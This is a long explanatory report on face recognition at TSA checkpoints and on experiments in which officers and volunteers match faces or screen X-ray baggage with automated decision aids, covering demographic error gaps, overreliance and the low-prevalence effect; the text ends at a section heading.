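In January 2025, DHS published a report on its uses of face recognition. It drew on tests of TSA's systems in 2023 and 2024 with more than 1,600 volunteers, according to Nextgov's *TSA’s facial recognition tech is highly accurate, review says*. Both steps of the podium check, taking the photograph and matching it, worked more than 99% of the time. The whole check took 23 seconds on average.

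The Touchless ID prototype did worse. Before matching, its software checked that the photograph contained a face, and this check worked for only 93% of volunteers. Matching was more than 99% accurate. At these rates, about 70 of every 1,000 travellers would have failed at the face check and fewer than 10 at matching.

The success rate for taking photographs ranged from 88% to 97% depending on skin tone and self-reported race, gender and age, according to a DHS passage quoted in Biometric Update's *DHS releases ‘comprehensive’ report on use of face biometric systems*. The worst group's failure rate was therefore four times the best group's, 12% against 3%. MeriTalk reported lower success for volunteers with darker skin. TSA added a manual way to take the photograph, which DHS said took 2 to 3 seconds, and the two agencies planned to test new photo-taking software later in 2025.

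The delay is short, but some travellers face it more often than others, and this can mislead officers. An officer who has to step in more often for dark-skinned travellers could conclude that the machine is bad at recognising them, or that they are more suspicious. Neither conclusion follows when the software has failed to find a face in the photograph, because it hasn't yet compared the traveller with anyone. If the display distinguished "no photograph" from "no match", the officer would at least know which had happened.

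Capture problems often have simple physical causes. Sirotin (2021) links the lightness of a person's face to illumination, colour balance and the range of brightness the camera can record. Height affects the distance to the camera, the angle of the head and the position of the face in the picture, while glasses can hide the eyes. He suggests adjusting the lighting, moving the camera and asking people to take off their glasses. An agency can do all of this without changing the algorithm, and officers can do some of it themselves.

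### Differences between groups

Better photographs reduce false non-matches much more reliably than false matches. NIST's *FRTE Demographics* explains that false non-matches depend strongly on image quality. They can occur when a dark face gets too little light, a pale face gets too much, or the camera isn't adjusted for a very tall or short person. False matches mostly happen because two faces are alike, and they occur even in excellent photographs. They can be more common in a particular group if the developer trained the algorithm on too few faces from that group.

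Bad photographs can cause false matches as well. Grother shows that false matches became more common when heads were turned to the side, and that very small, coarse images of different people could get high similarity scores. A match based on a poor photograph therefore deserves less trust than one based on a good photograph, even when the screen shows the same word for both.

In 2019, NIST tested nearly 200 algorithms on more than 18 million images and found that the accuracy of most of them varied widely between demographic groups (*Face Technology Evaluations*). But results depend heavily on the product. In the DHS laboratory tests that Sirotin described in 2022, the best systems identified more than 98% of people in every group, while the median system fell short of the required rate for volunteers with darker skin.

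The 2025 report found small gaps between groups for TSA's podium device. MeriTalk gives a matching rate of 98% for Black volunteers and more than 99% for white volunteers. According to Nextgov, DHS did not consider the variation significant. Still, the 2% failure rate for Black volunteers is at least twice the rate for white volunteers, and small samples make such gaps hard to confirm. If a quarter of 1,600 volunteers were Black, a 2% failure rate would mean only eight people.

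DHS acknowledged this problem in its tests of some CBP systems. Matching worked 98% of the time for people with darker skin and more than 99% for people with lighter skin, but DHS had designed the tests to reliably detect only differences of 5 percentage points or more. That margin is wide when failures are this rare. If one group failed 1% of the time and another 5%, the second would fail five times as often, and the test could still miss the difference.

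The CBP tests also showed a gap by age. At portals for Global Entry, a programme for vetted travellers, matching worked for 97% of people aged 18 to 30 and for more than 99% of other age groups, possibly because some of the younger volunteers' stored photographs dated from their teens. Grother reports that when an algorithm from Clearview AI searched 1.6 million people, it missed 15.5% of women and 22.3% of men whose stored photographs had been taken ten years earlier, in their early teens. Some other algorithms did much better.

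False match rates can vary more than any of these success rates. Grother reports that, at a single threshold, one algorithm from the company Innovatrics falsely matched about 1 in 24,000 pairs of Polish men aged 20 to 35 and about 1 in 1,550 pairs of Ghanaian men in the same age range, a fifteenfold difference. IDEMIA says its algorithm is in the top tier for fairness on false matches in one-to-many searches, but its announcement gives no figures by group.

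The gap can be even wider in one-to-many searches. Grother reports that one algorithm falsely matched about 1 in 16 East Asian women and about 1 in 1,300 East European men who weren't in the gallery. NIST warns that the effect grows when both the gallery and the people searched include many members of an affected group. An airport with many flights to East Asia could therefore have more false matches than a national average suggests, even with a gallery of ordinary size.

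### People who look alike

Testers usually measure a false match rate on pairs of different people chosen without regard to resemblance. Many of these pairs are easy to tell apart because they differ in age, sex or origin. Suppose that 1 random pair in 20 shares all three, and that the algorithm falsely matches 1 in 1,550 of those pairs and 1 in a million of the rest. The overall rate is then about 1 in 30,000, which understates by a factor of about twenty the risk of a false match with someone of the same age, sex and origin as the person on the document.

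NIST's demographic tests partly address this problem by pairing people of the same sex, age group and region of birth. But these pairs are still strangers who resemble each other only by chance, while an impostor may use a relative's passport or choose a stolen one because the photo looks like them. The podium device's 0.17% is therefore not an estimate of the share of real impostors who would get through.

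Twins are the extreme case, and NIST (2022) studied them separately. Grother's results show that photographs of identical twins can score about as high as two photographs of one person. Raising the threshold doesn't solve this, because a setting strict enough to separate the twins would also reject many genuine travellers. Twins are not especially rare, since 3.2% of babies born in the United States in 2022 were twins, triplets or other multiples.

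Some people also try to deceive the machine by changing how they look to the camera or tampering with the photograph on the document. NIST runs separate tests of software for detecting such attempts, which ordinary false match rates don't cover. A low false match rate among honest volunteers is therefore weak evidence that the machine would stop a determined attacker.

Grother thinks people may be better than algorithms at telling twins and siblings apart, if the images are good enough. He thinks people may also be better at ruling out a match by spotting a small feature that appears in only one of the photographs. He considers algorithms far better with unfamiliar faces in general, especially when the person comparing them is tired, untrained or short of time. If he is right, a scar or a differently shaped ear can be a good reason to question a match.

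### Acceptance tests and secret figures

Acceptance tests could give officers the most relevant figures, because they test the product the agency is buying at the settings it intends to use. But they usually check only whether the product meets the minimum in the contract. A supplier that runs its own test also has an interest in passing. IDSL advises agencies to test with photographs, galleries and a mix of people similar to those they expect in use, and to choose the supplier based on the results. For the podium device, TSA and DHS officials told Nextgov that they also do limited testing in the field.

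Government laboratories test bag scanners with real explosives, but the public learns little more than which models passed. Authorities keep the detection rates and the exact requirements secret. Academic researchers publish results for their own software on open collections of X-ray images. These results show what is technically possible, but they can't replace test results for a certified scanner, which uses different software and has to find different things.

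An officer can't judge how far to trust a scanner's alarm just from knowing that the scanner passed its test. Two scanners could meet the same standard even if one flags 90% of threats and 5% of harmless bags, while the other flags 95% of threats and 20% of harmless bags. If threats are equally rare in both lanes, an alarm from the first scanner is nearly four times as likely to be real. An officer who moves between them without knowing these rates has no good reason to treat their alarms differently, and will have to learn the difference from experience.

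A published list of what a scanner tends to miss would help anyone planning an attack, so there is good reason to keep it secret. There is less reason to keep false alarm rates from officers, who already see the false alarms every day. An agency could tell them how often each type of alarm turns out to be harmless without revealing what the scanner misses. Leaked rates would still pose some risk, because they give some indication of how sensitive the scanner is.

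When an officer clears a bag that later proves to contain a weapon, outsiders can't tell whether the officer ignored good advice from the machine or had learned from thousands of false alarms that its advice was poor. More is public about face recognition. In the 2022 DHS rally, 23 of the 40 combinations fell short, but DHS withheld the companies' names, so the public can't tell whether any of those 23 used a TSA supplier's product.

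These error rates don't account for officers' judgement. Grother shows how much this can matter, using a type of search that always returns a fixed number of candidates, however low their scores. If the person being searched for isn't in the gallery, every candidate is wrong, so the algorithm's false alarm rate is 100%. Whether the search ends in a mistake then depends entirely on the reviewer, whose performance, according to Grother, is affected by factors including training, aptitude, fatigue, the display and the time allowed.

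## Experiments on people matching faces with a machine's verdict

Officers can correct a machine's mistakes only if they can see them, and most people are poor at comparing strangers' faces. People recognise faces they know very easily, which may lead them to overestimate how well they can match unfamiliar ones. In standard tests, the average person gets 10% to 30% of unfamiliar pairs wrong, according to *Trust in automation and the accuracy of human–algorithm teams* (Carragher, Sturman and Hancock, 2024). *Effects of time pressure and time passage on face-matching accuracy* (Fysh and Bindemann, 2017) puts the error rate at up to 20% even when both pictures are sharp, evenly lit and taken from the front.

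### Passport officers without a machine

In *Passport Officers' Errors in Face Matching*, White, Kemp and colleagues (2014) tested whether officers who compare faces for a living do better. They ran the test at the Sydney Passport Office on ordinary working days. Students posing as applicants handed numbered cards to thirty officers at their desks. The officer typed in the number, and a laptop displayed a photograph of either that student or a similar-looking one for ten seconds. The students couldn't see the screen, so their behaviour couldn't reveal whether the photograph was of them.

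The officers accepted 14% of the photographs that showed someone else and rejected 6% of the genuine ones. The test was in some ways easier than real work. The genuine photographs were only a few days old, and the researchers chose each lookalike from just 17 students of the same sex, while someone with many stolen passports to choose from could find a closer match.

The officers in the study had spent an average of eight and a half years in the job, and a few had spent more than twenty, but those with longer service were no more accurate. Two years later, 27 officers and 38 students compared pairs of photographs and did about equally well. Together they correctly judged 71% of the pairs showing one person and 89% of the pairs showing two. The officers took much longer to answer, but the extra time helped only when they had to match a new photograph to the same person's official ID. On a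 standard face-matching test they scored 79%, against 81% for the general population.

White and colleagues suggest that officers don't improve because they rarely find out whether they were right. Nearly all had also taken a short course on comparing faces feature by feature, with no visible benefit. Officers' accuracy varied widely. Some made no mistakes, while others scored below 70% on tasks where guessing would give 50%. The researchers therefore recommend choosing staff for their ability to match faces.

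Regular use of face recognition software doesn't seem to help either. White, Dunn and colleagues (2015), in *Error Rates in Users of Automatic Face Recognition Software*, gave people lists of similar faces that the software had picked for a passport photograph, and asked whether the applicant was among them. Untrained students made mistakes on roughly half the lists, and so did passport officers who checked about 60 such lists a day. Searching a list is harder than comparing one traveller with one licence, so the error rate doesn't carry over to the podium, but the finding that officers did no better than students may well do so.

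### Following labels that are wrong

*Human–Computer Interaction in Face Matching* (Fysh and Bindemann, 2018) reports three experiments in which each pair of faces appeared next to a made-up machine verdict. Each experiment had 30 students and 210 pairs, of which only 15 showed two different people. The verdict was a coloured label that read "same", "different" or "unresolved". In the first two experiments, 60% of the labels were right, 20% were wrong and 20% were unresolved.

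The researchers told the first group to ignore the labels, but the labels still influenced the students' answers. They got 81% of the matching pairs right when the label was right and 72% when it was wrong. For pairs showing two different people, the figures were 69% and 61%.

The second group had instructions to check each pair carefully because some labels were wrong, which is closer to what an agency asks of its officers. The labels affected this group more:

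| Label | Correct on same-person pairs | Correct on different-person pairs |
|---|---|---|
| Right | 85% | 70% |
| Unresolved | 74% | 69% |
| Wrong | 66% | 48% |

On pairs of different people, which represent impostors, a correct warning barely helped the students compared with an unresolved label, while a wrong "same" label lowered their accuracy by about 20 points. So in this experiment the labels made people worse at catching impostors and better at recognising genuine travellers.

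To build trust in the third group, the researchers removed all wrong labels from the first two-thirds of the task and, at the start, told students after each answer whether it was right. When wrong labels then appeared, students were less accurate with them than with right labels, by 25 points on matching pairs and 39 points on pairs of different people. The 39-point figure is shaky because each student saw only one pair of different people with a wrong label in that part of the task. Still, the results are worrying for checkpoints, where officers may go for months without noticing a false match.

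Howard, Rabbitt and Sirotin (2020), in *Human-algorithm teaming in face recognition*, ran a larger experiment at DHS's Maryland Test Facility. They recruited 376 volunteers and dropped 33 who misjudged pairs of celebrities. The rest rated 12 pairs of faces on a seven-point scale, from certain that the faces belonged to different people to certain that they belonged to the same person. Some volunteers saw no labels, while others saw labels that supposedly came from a computer or another person and were right half the time.

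Volunteers judged 17% of the pairs showing two different people to be the same person when the pairs were labelled "different", and 25% when they were labelled "same". Whether the label supposedly came from a computer or a human made no difference, although more volunteers said they distrusted other people (18%) than computers (8%). How much people say they trust a machine therefore does not reliably predict how much they will rely on it.

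Labels have more influence when the faces are harder to see. In *COVID-19 masks increase the influence of face recognition algorithm decisions* (Barragan, Howard and colleagues, 2022), 150 people did much the same task, but for some of them the researchers digitally added a mask to one face in each pair. Without masks, people accepted 16% of different-person pairs labelled "different" and 21% of those labelled "same". With masks, they accepted 13% and 33%. Accuracy fell from about 80% to between 63% and 70%, but the volunteers felt just as confident as before. An officer looking at a badly lit photograph may likewise rely more on the machine's verdict without noticing.

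### Distraction or bias

A wrong label could cause mistakes in two ways. Fysh and Bindemann suggest that people may attend to the label instead of the faces. If so, their sensitivity should fall. Alternatively, people may look at the faces as carefully as before but treat the label as extra evidence, in which case only their criterion should move.

Howard and colleagues found that labels clearly shifted people's criterion, which is how readily they judged two faces to be the same person. Sensitivity (d'), the ability to tell matching pairs from non-matching ones, was 1.39 without labels, 1.38 after "different" and 1.24 after "same", and the differences were within the margin of error. In the unmasked part of Barragan and colleagues' experiment, sensitivity was, if anything, slightly higher with labels (1.66 and 1.74) than without (1.56).

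The evidence is less clear for masked faces. Sensitivity was 1.19 after the label "different" and 0.67 after "same", which would fit some loss of attention. However, the margins of error overlapped, and nobody judged masked faces without a label, so there is no baseline. The gap nearly disappeared in a second experiment with 497 people, who were also told how accurate the machine supposedly was. Bias is a better explanation than loss of attention, at least when people can see the faces well.

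Even so, the data from Howard and colleagues can't rule out a little blind copying. Suppose the volunteers had copied the label on 7% of pairs without looking at the faces, and judged the rest as they would have without labels. They would then have accepted about 25% of the different-person pairs labelled "same" and 18% of those labelled "different", almost exactly what the researchers observed. Sensitivity would have dropped by only about 0.1, too little for an experiment of this size to detect.

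Bias towards a machine's verdict can also be reasonable. Under signal detection theory, people with a useful machine should shift their criterion towards its verdict. Doing so didn't help these volunteers because their labels were random, but they had no way of knowing that. To find out whether people follow a machine too much or too little, researchers have to give them one whose verdicts are informative.

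### Better than alone, worse than the machine

*Simulated Automated Facial Recognition Systems as Decision-Aids in Forensic Face Matching Tasks* (Carragher and Hancock, 2022) reports five face-matching experiments with British adults recruited online. Each person judged 84 pairs of faces without help and then another 84. Half the pairs in each set showed two different people. For the second set, some people saw "Computer says:" followed by "same" or "different", while a control group still got no help. The verdicts came from a real algorithm, but the researchers reversed some of them to introduce mistakes.

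The other two studies in the table used similar simulated machines and American volunteers. Carragher and colleagues tested 160 people, and Hua, Hancock and Carragher tested 129 in *Time Pressure Increases Automation Reliance in a Face Matching Task* (2025). The last column gives the improvement as a share of the gap between people alone and the machine alone, so anyone who accepted every verdict would score 100%.

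| Study and condition | Machine alone | People alone | People with machine | Share of gap closed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Carragher and Hancock, verdict only | 97.6% | 75.5% | 83.5% | 36% |
| Carragher and Hancock, verdict and similarity score | 97.6% | 76.2% | 86.6% | 49% |
| Carragher and Hancock, accuracy stated | 92.9% | 76.6% | 84.0% | 45% |
| Carragher and Hancock, accuracy not stated | 92.9% | 74.3% | 81.2% | 37% |
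| Carragher and Hancock, machine wrong on easy pairs | 90.5% | 75.3% | 82.9% | 50% |
| Carragher and Hancock, machine wrong on hard pairs | 90.5% | 76.5% | 83.1% | 47% |
| Carragher and colleagues | 95.0% | 82.2% | 91.3% | 71% |
| Hua and colleagues | 92.3% | 65.3% | 78.9% | 50% |

In every case, people were more accurate with the machine's help than alone, but would have done better still by accepting all its verdicts. The help usually closed between a third and a half of the gap between their accuracy alone and the machine's. In the top row, people had a d' of 1.67 alone and the machine had 3.96. An ideal team would have reached about 4.3 if the person's and machine's errors were independent, but the real one reached 2.34. *Understanding the influence of design-related factors on human–AI teaming* (2026) likewise reports that the algorithm outperformed most people even when they had its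 help.

The most discouraging results came when the machine made mistakes only on easy pairs, which about nine in ten people or more got right unaided. People who saw the machine's verdicts scored 82.9% against its 90.5%, although Carragher and Hancock had predicted that they would beat it by correcting these obvious mistakes and accepting its other verdicts. When the verdict on an easy pair was wrong, people did worse than when they had no verdict at all. People sometimes catch a machine's absurd errors, but this experiment gives no reason to count on that, as agencies often do when they justify human review.

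Two further groups worked with a machine that was right only 54.8% of the time, and their accuracy hardly changed. It went from 73.9% to 73.6% in the group that knew how poor the machine was, and from 76.0% to 75.0% in the group that didn't. Carragher and Hancock take this as a sign that people can sense how accurate a machine is. But people may have followed both machines to the same degree. In the standard signal detection model, a shift in criterion big enough to add seven points with the 92.9% machine would lower accuracy by less than one point with the 54.8% machine, because the gains and losses nearly cancel.

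If people had gained their seven points by blindly copying the good machine on a random share of pairs, they would have lost about eight points by copying the poor one equally often. They lost one point at most, so either they copied the poor machine much less, or they were mainly shifting their criterion, as Howard and colleagues concluded.

### Two, five or ten seconds

Officers have a reason to hurry when people are queuing. Without a time limit, people usually take five or six seconds to compare two faces. Hua and colleagues showed each volunteer 26 pairs of faces for 2 seconds each, 26 for 5 seconds and 26 for 10 seconds. After each pair disappeared, the volunteers rated it on a six-point scale from "definitely same" to "definitely different". They then saw their answer beside the machine's verdict and gave a final answer without seeing the faces again.

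All the volunteers knew that the machine was right 92.3% of the time. It made six mistakes in the 78 pairs. At each viewing time, it called one matching pair "different" and one mismatching pair "same". The volunteers gave their own answer before they saw the machine's verdict, so the researchers could count how often the verdict changed their minds.

The volunteers were right 65.3% of the time before the machine's verdict and 78.9% afterwards. Their unaided accuracy was about 63% after 2 seconds and 68% after 10. With the verdict, these figures rose to 77.6% and 79.8%, which narrowed the gap from about 5 percentage points to about 2. The volunteers also changed their answers more often after 2 seconds (17.7% of pairs) than after 10 (14.8%). An earlier version of the experiment, with easier faces, showed the same pattern but no statistically significant effect.

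When the machine was wrong, many people gave up an answer they had already got right. Accuracy on those pairs fell by 44% of its starting value with 2 seconds of viewing, 45% with 5 seconds and 31% with 10. This is overreliance in the strict sense, since these people had answered correctly a moment earlier. Hurry may make it worse, but the difference between the viewing times was not statistically significant. With only two machine errors at each viewing time, the experiment could easily have missed a real effect.

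People switched to the machine's answer mainly when they were unsure. They did so on 30% of the pairs where they had been guessing, but on only 7% of those where they had chosen "definitely". Their confidence wasn't reliable enough to make this a good strategy. Their "definitely" answers were right 74% of the time, compared with 92.3% for the machine, and when a person who felt certain disagreed with the machine, the machine was still more likely to be right.

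### Accepting wrong verdicts and overruling right ones

People can do worse than the machine only by overruling some of its correct verdicts, because accepting all its mistakes would just leave them level with it. In Hua and colleagues' experiment, the machine made 6 mistakes in 78 pairs, while the average volunteer made about 16. Even if volunteers had accepted all 6 of the machine's mistakes, they must have made at least 10 more on average by rejecting correct verdicts.

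In the data published by Carragher and colleagues, people who had the machine's help got an average of about 3.5 of 40 pairs wrong. About 0.9 of these mistakes came from accepting a wrong verdict and about 2.6 from overruling a right one. So in experiments where the machine is much more accurate than the person, relying on it too little reduces accuracy more than relying on it too much.

An agency can't conclude from this that its officers should simply follow the machine, because accepting a wrong "match" lets an impostor through, while overruling a correct one only causes a delay. In most of these experiments, half the pairs showed different people, so the totals are a poor guide to how often each mistake would happen where impostors are rare.

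The results for mismatching pairs, which show two different people, matter most for security, and they are worse than the overall figures. In Carragher and Hancock's first experiment, correct verdicts raised accuracy by about 12 points on matching pairs and only about 6 on mismatching pairs, relative to the control group. Wrong "same" verdicts lowered accuracy by about 12 points, though this figure is rough because only two mismatching pairs carried a wrong verdict. The results of Fysh and Bindemann's second experiment were in the same direction. People seem to find it easier to accept a correct "same" verdict about a genuine traveller than to use a correct "different" verdict about an impostor.

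Telling officers to trust the machine more should make them overrule fewer of its correct verdicts, but it will probably also make them accept more of its mistakes. Telling them to be sceptical would do the opposite. Both errors will become less common only if people get better at telling which verdicts are wrong. Participants in Hua and colleagues' experiment could do this a little. When their first answer differed from the machine's, they switched to its answer about half the time if it was right, and between 31% and 45% of the time if it was wrong.

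### People who trust the machine more

Before 160 volunteers used the machine, Carragher and colleagues asked them whether they trusted it to help. The 130 who said yes typically improved by 10 percentage points, and the 30 who said no by about 6. People also improved more if they rated their trust in the machine well above their confidence in their own ability, although the correlation was moderate (0.32). That confidence was almost unrelated to how well they matched faces.

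The machine gave people the wrong verdict on two of the 40 pairs of faces. Those who trusted it got an average of 1.06 of these two pairs right, and those who didn't got 1.33. Without a verdict, both groups had scored about 1.55 on equivalent pairs. People who trusted the machine still did better overall because it was right on the other 38 pairs. They might well have done worse with an inaccurate machine, so the experiment supports trusting accurate machines but not machines in general. The experiment also didn't assign people to trust or distrust the machine, so some other difference between the groups may explain part of the result.

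Most of the volunteers expected to score lower than the machine, which they knew was 95% accurate. On average they predicted that they would score 81.5% with its help, and only 12 of the 160 thought they would beat it. In fact 37 did, and 15 of those made no mistakes. Another 37 scored exactly 95%. Eight of these had accepted every verdict, while another eight had corrected both of the machine's mistakes but also overruled two correct verdicts.

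The people who equalled or beat the machine had also done better on their own at the start, getting 85.7% right against 79.2% for the others. This fits White and colleagues' advice to select officers for their ability. But Carragher and Hancock found no link between how good people were alone and how much the machine improved their sensitivity. The test was also short, at 40 pairs, so some of the 15 perfect scorers were probably lucky, and the researchers didn't retest them.

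### How far the results carry over

Nearly everyone who used a machine in the one-to-one experiments was a student or a paid volunteer with no training. That matters less for how well people compare faces, since Sydney's passport officers did no better than students, but it may matter a great deal for how much they rely on the machine. Howard and colleagues expect that officers who see many false non-matches with innocent causes could get into the habit of overruling every non-match. An hour in a laboratory can't reproduce this, and none of these experiments gave working officers a machine's verdict on a single pair of faces.

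The machines also differed from those at a checkpoint. Their accuracy ranged from 50% to 97.6%, and most of their mistakes were artificial. The algorithm behind Carragher and Hancock's verdicts got all 168 pairs right, so the researchers had to invent its errors, usually by reversing the verdicts closest to its threshold. According to Barragan and colleagues, modern commercial algorithms would make no errors on the faces in their study either. The experiments therefore provide little evidence about how people handle the lookalikes who cause most real false matches.

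Researchers also pick difficult pairs so that scores don't bunch near 100%. A volunteer's score of 65% therefore doesn't show how often an officer would misjudge ordinary travellers, most of whom look much like their photographs. Comparing the scores of people alone, people with the machine's help, and the machine alone is more informative than any single score.

Finally, the aided experiments all used photographs, and in Hua and colleagues' work the faces were no longer visible when the verdict appeared. An officer at a podium can look again or question the traveller. Having the person present may not make the comparison easier, since White and colleagues report that matching a live face to a photograph is as hard as matching two photographs. The advantage would have to come from what the officer does after having a doubt, which these experiments did not test because participants could only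 answer "same" or "different".

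## Experiments on baggage screeners with automated threat detection

Unlike an officer comparing two faces, a baggage screener has to search for the target. A bag can hold dozens of overlapping objects. The screener doesn't know whether it contains a gun, a knife or the parts of a bomb, and nearly all bags contain no threat. Screeners can miss a threat because they never look at it, or because they look at it and mistake it for something harmless. The frames that the software draws around suspected threats may help with both problems, but a misplaced frame can draw attention away from the real threat.

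Most of the baggage experiments tested working screeners, unlike the face-matching experiments with machine verdicts. Most also come from one network of researchers in Switzerland, based at two universities and at CASRA, a Zurich research centre that develops tests for screeners. The participants judge X-ray images on a simulator, and calling an image dangerous counts as sending the bag to be searched.

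### Who benefits from the software

*Automation in airport security X-ray screening of cabin baggage* (Hättenschwiler, Sterchi and colleagues, 2018) compared three ways of screening for explosives. In the first, screeners had no detection software. In the second, the software marked suspicious areas and screeners decided on screen whether each alarm was real. In the third, an alarm counted as a decision to search the bag, whatever the screener thought. Participants came from two international airports and differed in experience.

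Experienced screeners were already good at finding complete bombs, which have recognisable parts such as wires and a detonator. The software helped them only with bare explosives, which lack these parts. It made screeners with less than a year in the job substantially better at finding both. The teams detected the most explosives when alarms led automatically to a search, but this also produced slightly more false alarms.

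*Expertise, Automation and Trust in X-Ray Screening of Cabin Baggage* (Chavaillaz, Schwaninger and colleagues, 2019) also found that beginners gained more. In the study, 30 certified screeners and 31 students looked for guns and knives in 265 grey X-ray images, half of which contained a weapon. Half the participants had a decision aid, which they could set to frame the suspicious object, frame the whole bag, or show nothing. About 75% of its alarms were correct, and it never missed a weapon.

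In a test beforehand, the screeners had a d' of 2.60 and the students 1.63. The aid made the students more accurate but had no detectable effect on the screeners. With only 15 people in each group, the experiment could have missed a small benefit for the screeners.

The screeners agreed with 76% of the aid's alarms and 96% of its all-clears, compared with 58% and 88% for the students. Chavaillaz and colleagues suggest that the screeners judged the aid's reliability better and used it to confirm their own decisions. A simpler explanation is that skilled people are right more often on their own, so they agree with a good aid more often even if it doesn't influence them. The students' disagreement with 12% of the all-clears is easier to interpret, because every one of those disagreements was a mistake they could have avoided by following the aid.

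### Ignoring true alarms

The 2020 experiment by Hügli and colleagues tested 122 screeners with simulated explosives detectors of different quality. Screeners followed alarms less often when fewer of them were real. Results were worst with a detector that marked 20% of harmless bags, so that only 30% of its alarms were real. Screeners using it ignored about half of the true alarms on bombs that were hard to recognise. Researchers call this a cry-wolf effect, in which people stop responding to real alarms after many false ones.

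Hügli and colleagues recommend giving screeners clear instructions on how to respond whenever fewer than half of the alarms are real. That condition probably holds at every checkpoint. Suppose as many as 1 image in 100 showed a bomb, counting simulated bombs, and the software marked 80% of these images and 5% of harmless bags. Only about 14% of its alarms would then be real. For half of them to be real, the software could mark no more than about 1 in 120 harmless bags.

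In *Benefits of Decision Support Systems in Relation to Task Difficulty*, the same team (Huegli, Merks and Schwaninger, 2022) then made the bombs harder to find by building them into laptops and other devices, such as speakerphones and kettles. They randomly divided 100 screeners into three groups and analysed the results of 98. Two groups saw the electronics in separate trays, one with software and one without. The third group had software but saw the electronics inside packed bags, as some airports now allow.

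Each screener judged 384 images, of which 16 contained a bomb, 16 a gun and 16 a knife. The software marked 12 of the bombs and 34 harmless images, so about one alarm in four was correct. The screeners knew the software's hit and false alarm rates and had practised with it. They had 15 seconds per image, a limit that many airports also use.

| Share of images the screeners called dangerous | Electronics in a tray | Electronics in the bag |
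|---|---|---|
| Bomb, marked by the software | 58% | 46% |
| Bomb, not marked | 40% | 18% |
| Harmless, marked | 13% | 8% |
| Harmless, not marked | 9% | 3% |

The screeners therefore ignored 42% of the true alarms when the electronics were in a tray and 54% when they were in the bag. Of all the bombs, marked or unmarked, they stopped a little over half of those in trays and about 39% of those in bags, while the software alone marked 75%.

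The screeners followed true alarms far more often than false ones, so they weren't dismissing alarms blindly. Their choices would have been close to ideal if missing a bomb were about as bad as searching a harmless bag. In the standard signal detection model, the figures for marked images fit people who treat a missed bomb as only 1 to 1.5 times as bad as an unnecessary search. That may be reasonable in a simulator, where neither mistake has consequences for the screener. At a checkpoint a missed bomb is vastly worse, so a screener who responds to alarms the same way there is searching far too few of the marked bags.

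### Bombs the software missed

The results for unmarked bombs look even worse, with screeners missing 60% of those in trays and 82% of those in bags. Huegli and colleagues conclude that the screeners relied too much on the absence of an alarm.

The experiment doesn't establish that screeners relied too much on the software. Each screener saw only four unmarked bombs, and a bomb inside a kettle may be hard to see with or without software. To show overreliance, the researchers would need to find that screeners miss the same bombs less often without the software. No group screened electronics inside bags without it, and the group that screened trays without it found fewer bombs overall than the group that had it. The software also didn't make screeners worse at finding guns and knives, which it never marked. If the absence of a mark had made them generally careless, they should have missed more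 of those too.

Screeners can find many unmarked bombs when the parts are visible. *Effects of false alarms and miscues of decision support systems* (Huegli, Chavaillaz and colleagues, 2025) reports a later experiment with bombs that were not built into electronics. The software again marked 75% of them, but the screeners found between 90% and 93%. Even if they caught every marked bomb, they must also have found at least 60% of the unmarked ones. Always following the software would therefore help with a bomb in a laptop but do harm with one whose wires and detonator are in view.

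Screeners' reported trust in the software did not reliably predict how they used it. In the 2022 experiment, the trust questionnaire scores of 59 screeners had no reliable connection with how often they followed alarms or accepted the absence of one. Chavaillaz and colleagues found no connection among certified screeners either, although students who reported more trust did follow more alarms. Screeners in the 2025 experiment rated their trust in the software at only about 3 out of 7, yet they made good use of its correct alarms.

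### Marks in the wrong place

The 2025 experiment was designed mainly to test what happens when explosives software marks a harmless object in a bag that contains a gun or knife somewhere else. The software is then wrong about the object but right, by luck, that the bag is dangerous. The researchers tested 112 screeners and analysed the results of 99. Each judged 534 images, including 64 with bombs, 32 with guns and 32 with knives.

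All the screeners saw 48 correct alarms and 32 wrong ones. The wrong alarms were all on harmless bags for one group, all on bags with a gun or knife elsewhere in the image for another, and split evenly between the two for a mixed group. The screeners knew that marks could be misplaced, but not how often.

The miss rate for knives was about 8 percentage points higher among screeners who saw misplaced marks than among those who saw only ordinary false alarms. The effect was smaller for guns, which are larger and vary less in shape. In the group with only misplaced marks, half of the knife images had one. If the marks did not increase misses in the other half, the miss rate for knives in the images with a misplaced mark was about 16 points higher.

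One possible explanation is that screeners stop searching once they find that the marked object is harmless. But the mixed group did about as badly with knives, although only a quarter of its knife images had a misplaced mark. Huegli and colleagues suggest that the screeners who saw only misplaced marks learned to treat a wrong alarm as a sign of a weapon elsewhere in the bag. Screeners could not learn this at a checkpoint, because nearly all wrong alarms there are on harmless bags.

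Earlier studies found larger effects. According to Huegli and colleagues, students in a 2005 experiment by Goh and colleagues missed most of the knives when the software had marked something else. The 2005 images were black and white, and colour may have made the weapons easier to see in the 2025 experiment. However, 24% of the 2025 images contained a threat, and the researchers expect misplaced marks to do more harm when threats are rare.

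### Why people miss rare threats

People miss a larger share of targets when targets are rare, even without software. Psychologists call this the low-prevalence effect. *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect* (Caruso, Fox and colleagues, 2026) cites experiments in which the share of missed targets rose from 10% to 30% or 40% just because the researchers made targets less common.

Wolfe and colleagues showed in 2013 that newly trained TSA screeners also miss a larger share of threats when threats are rare. The screeners searched, without feedback, long series of images in which threats were rare. Between these, they searched a short series in which threats were common and learned after each image whether they had been right. After the short series, they were more willing to report a threat than before, although threats were rare again.

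That change in readiness suggests that rarity affects the criterion more than the ability to see threats. Caruso and colleagues found the same pattern when they combined 62 comparisons from 29 publications. People needed much more evidence to report a target when targets were rare, but their sensitivity did not reliably change. The effect was not reliably different for professionals. Its size is uncertain because smaller studies tended to report larger effects, which can happen when researchers publish only striking results. Fewer than half of the eligible comparisons had enough data to be included.

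The criterion is only part of the explanation. *Using Eye Movements to Understand how Security Screeners Search for Threats*, a review, reports that people also look at fewer objects in each image as targets become rarer. A screener who never looks at a knife cannot recognise it, however little evidence they need to report a threat.

Threats at a checkpoint are far rarer than in almost any experiment. Most of the experiments that Caruso and colleagues reviewed used targets in 2% to 5% of images. Mitroff and Biggs, in *The ultra-rare-item effect*, got closer to real conditions by analysing millions of searches in Airport Scanner, a smartphone game. Players were very poor at finding the rarest items, and each tenfold drop in how often an item appeared lowered the detection rate by roughly the same number of percentage points. The players were members of the public with nothing at stake, so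 the figures don't apply to officers, but the pattern is a reason to expect officers to miss a larger share of threats at a checkpoint than in a laboratory.

Feedback may work in the opposite direction. Caruso and colleagues found that the effect was considerably larger when people were told after every image whether they had been right. When targets are rare, nearly all this feedback confirms that there was nothing to find, so people learn to expect nothing. Officers don't get such confirmation for the bags they clear, so laboratory experiments may exaggerate the effect. But nearly all the bags officers send to be searched turn out to be harmless, so they could still learn to expect nothing.

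### Projecting threats into images

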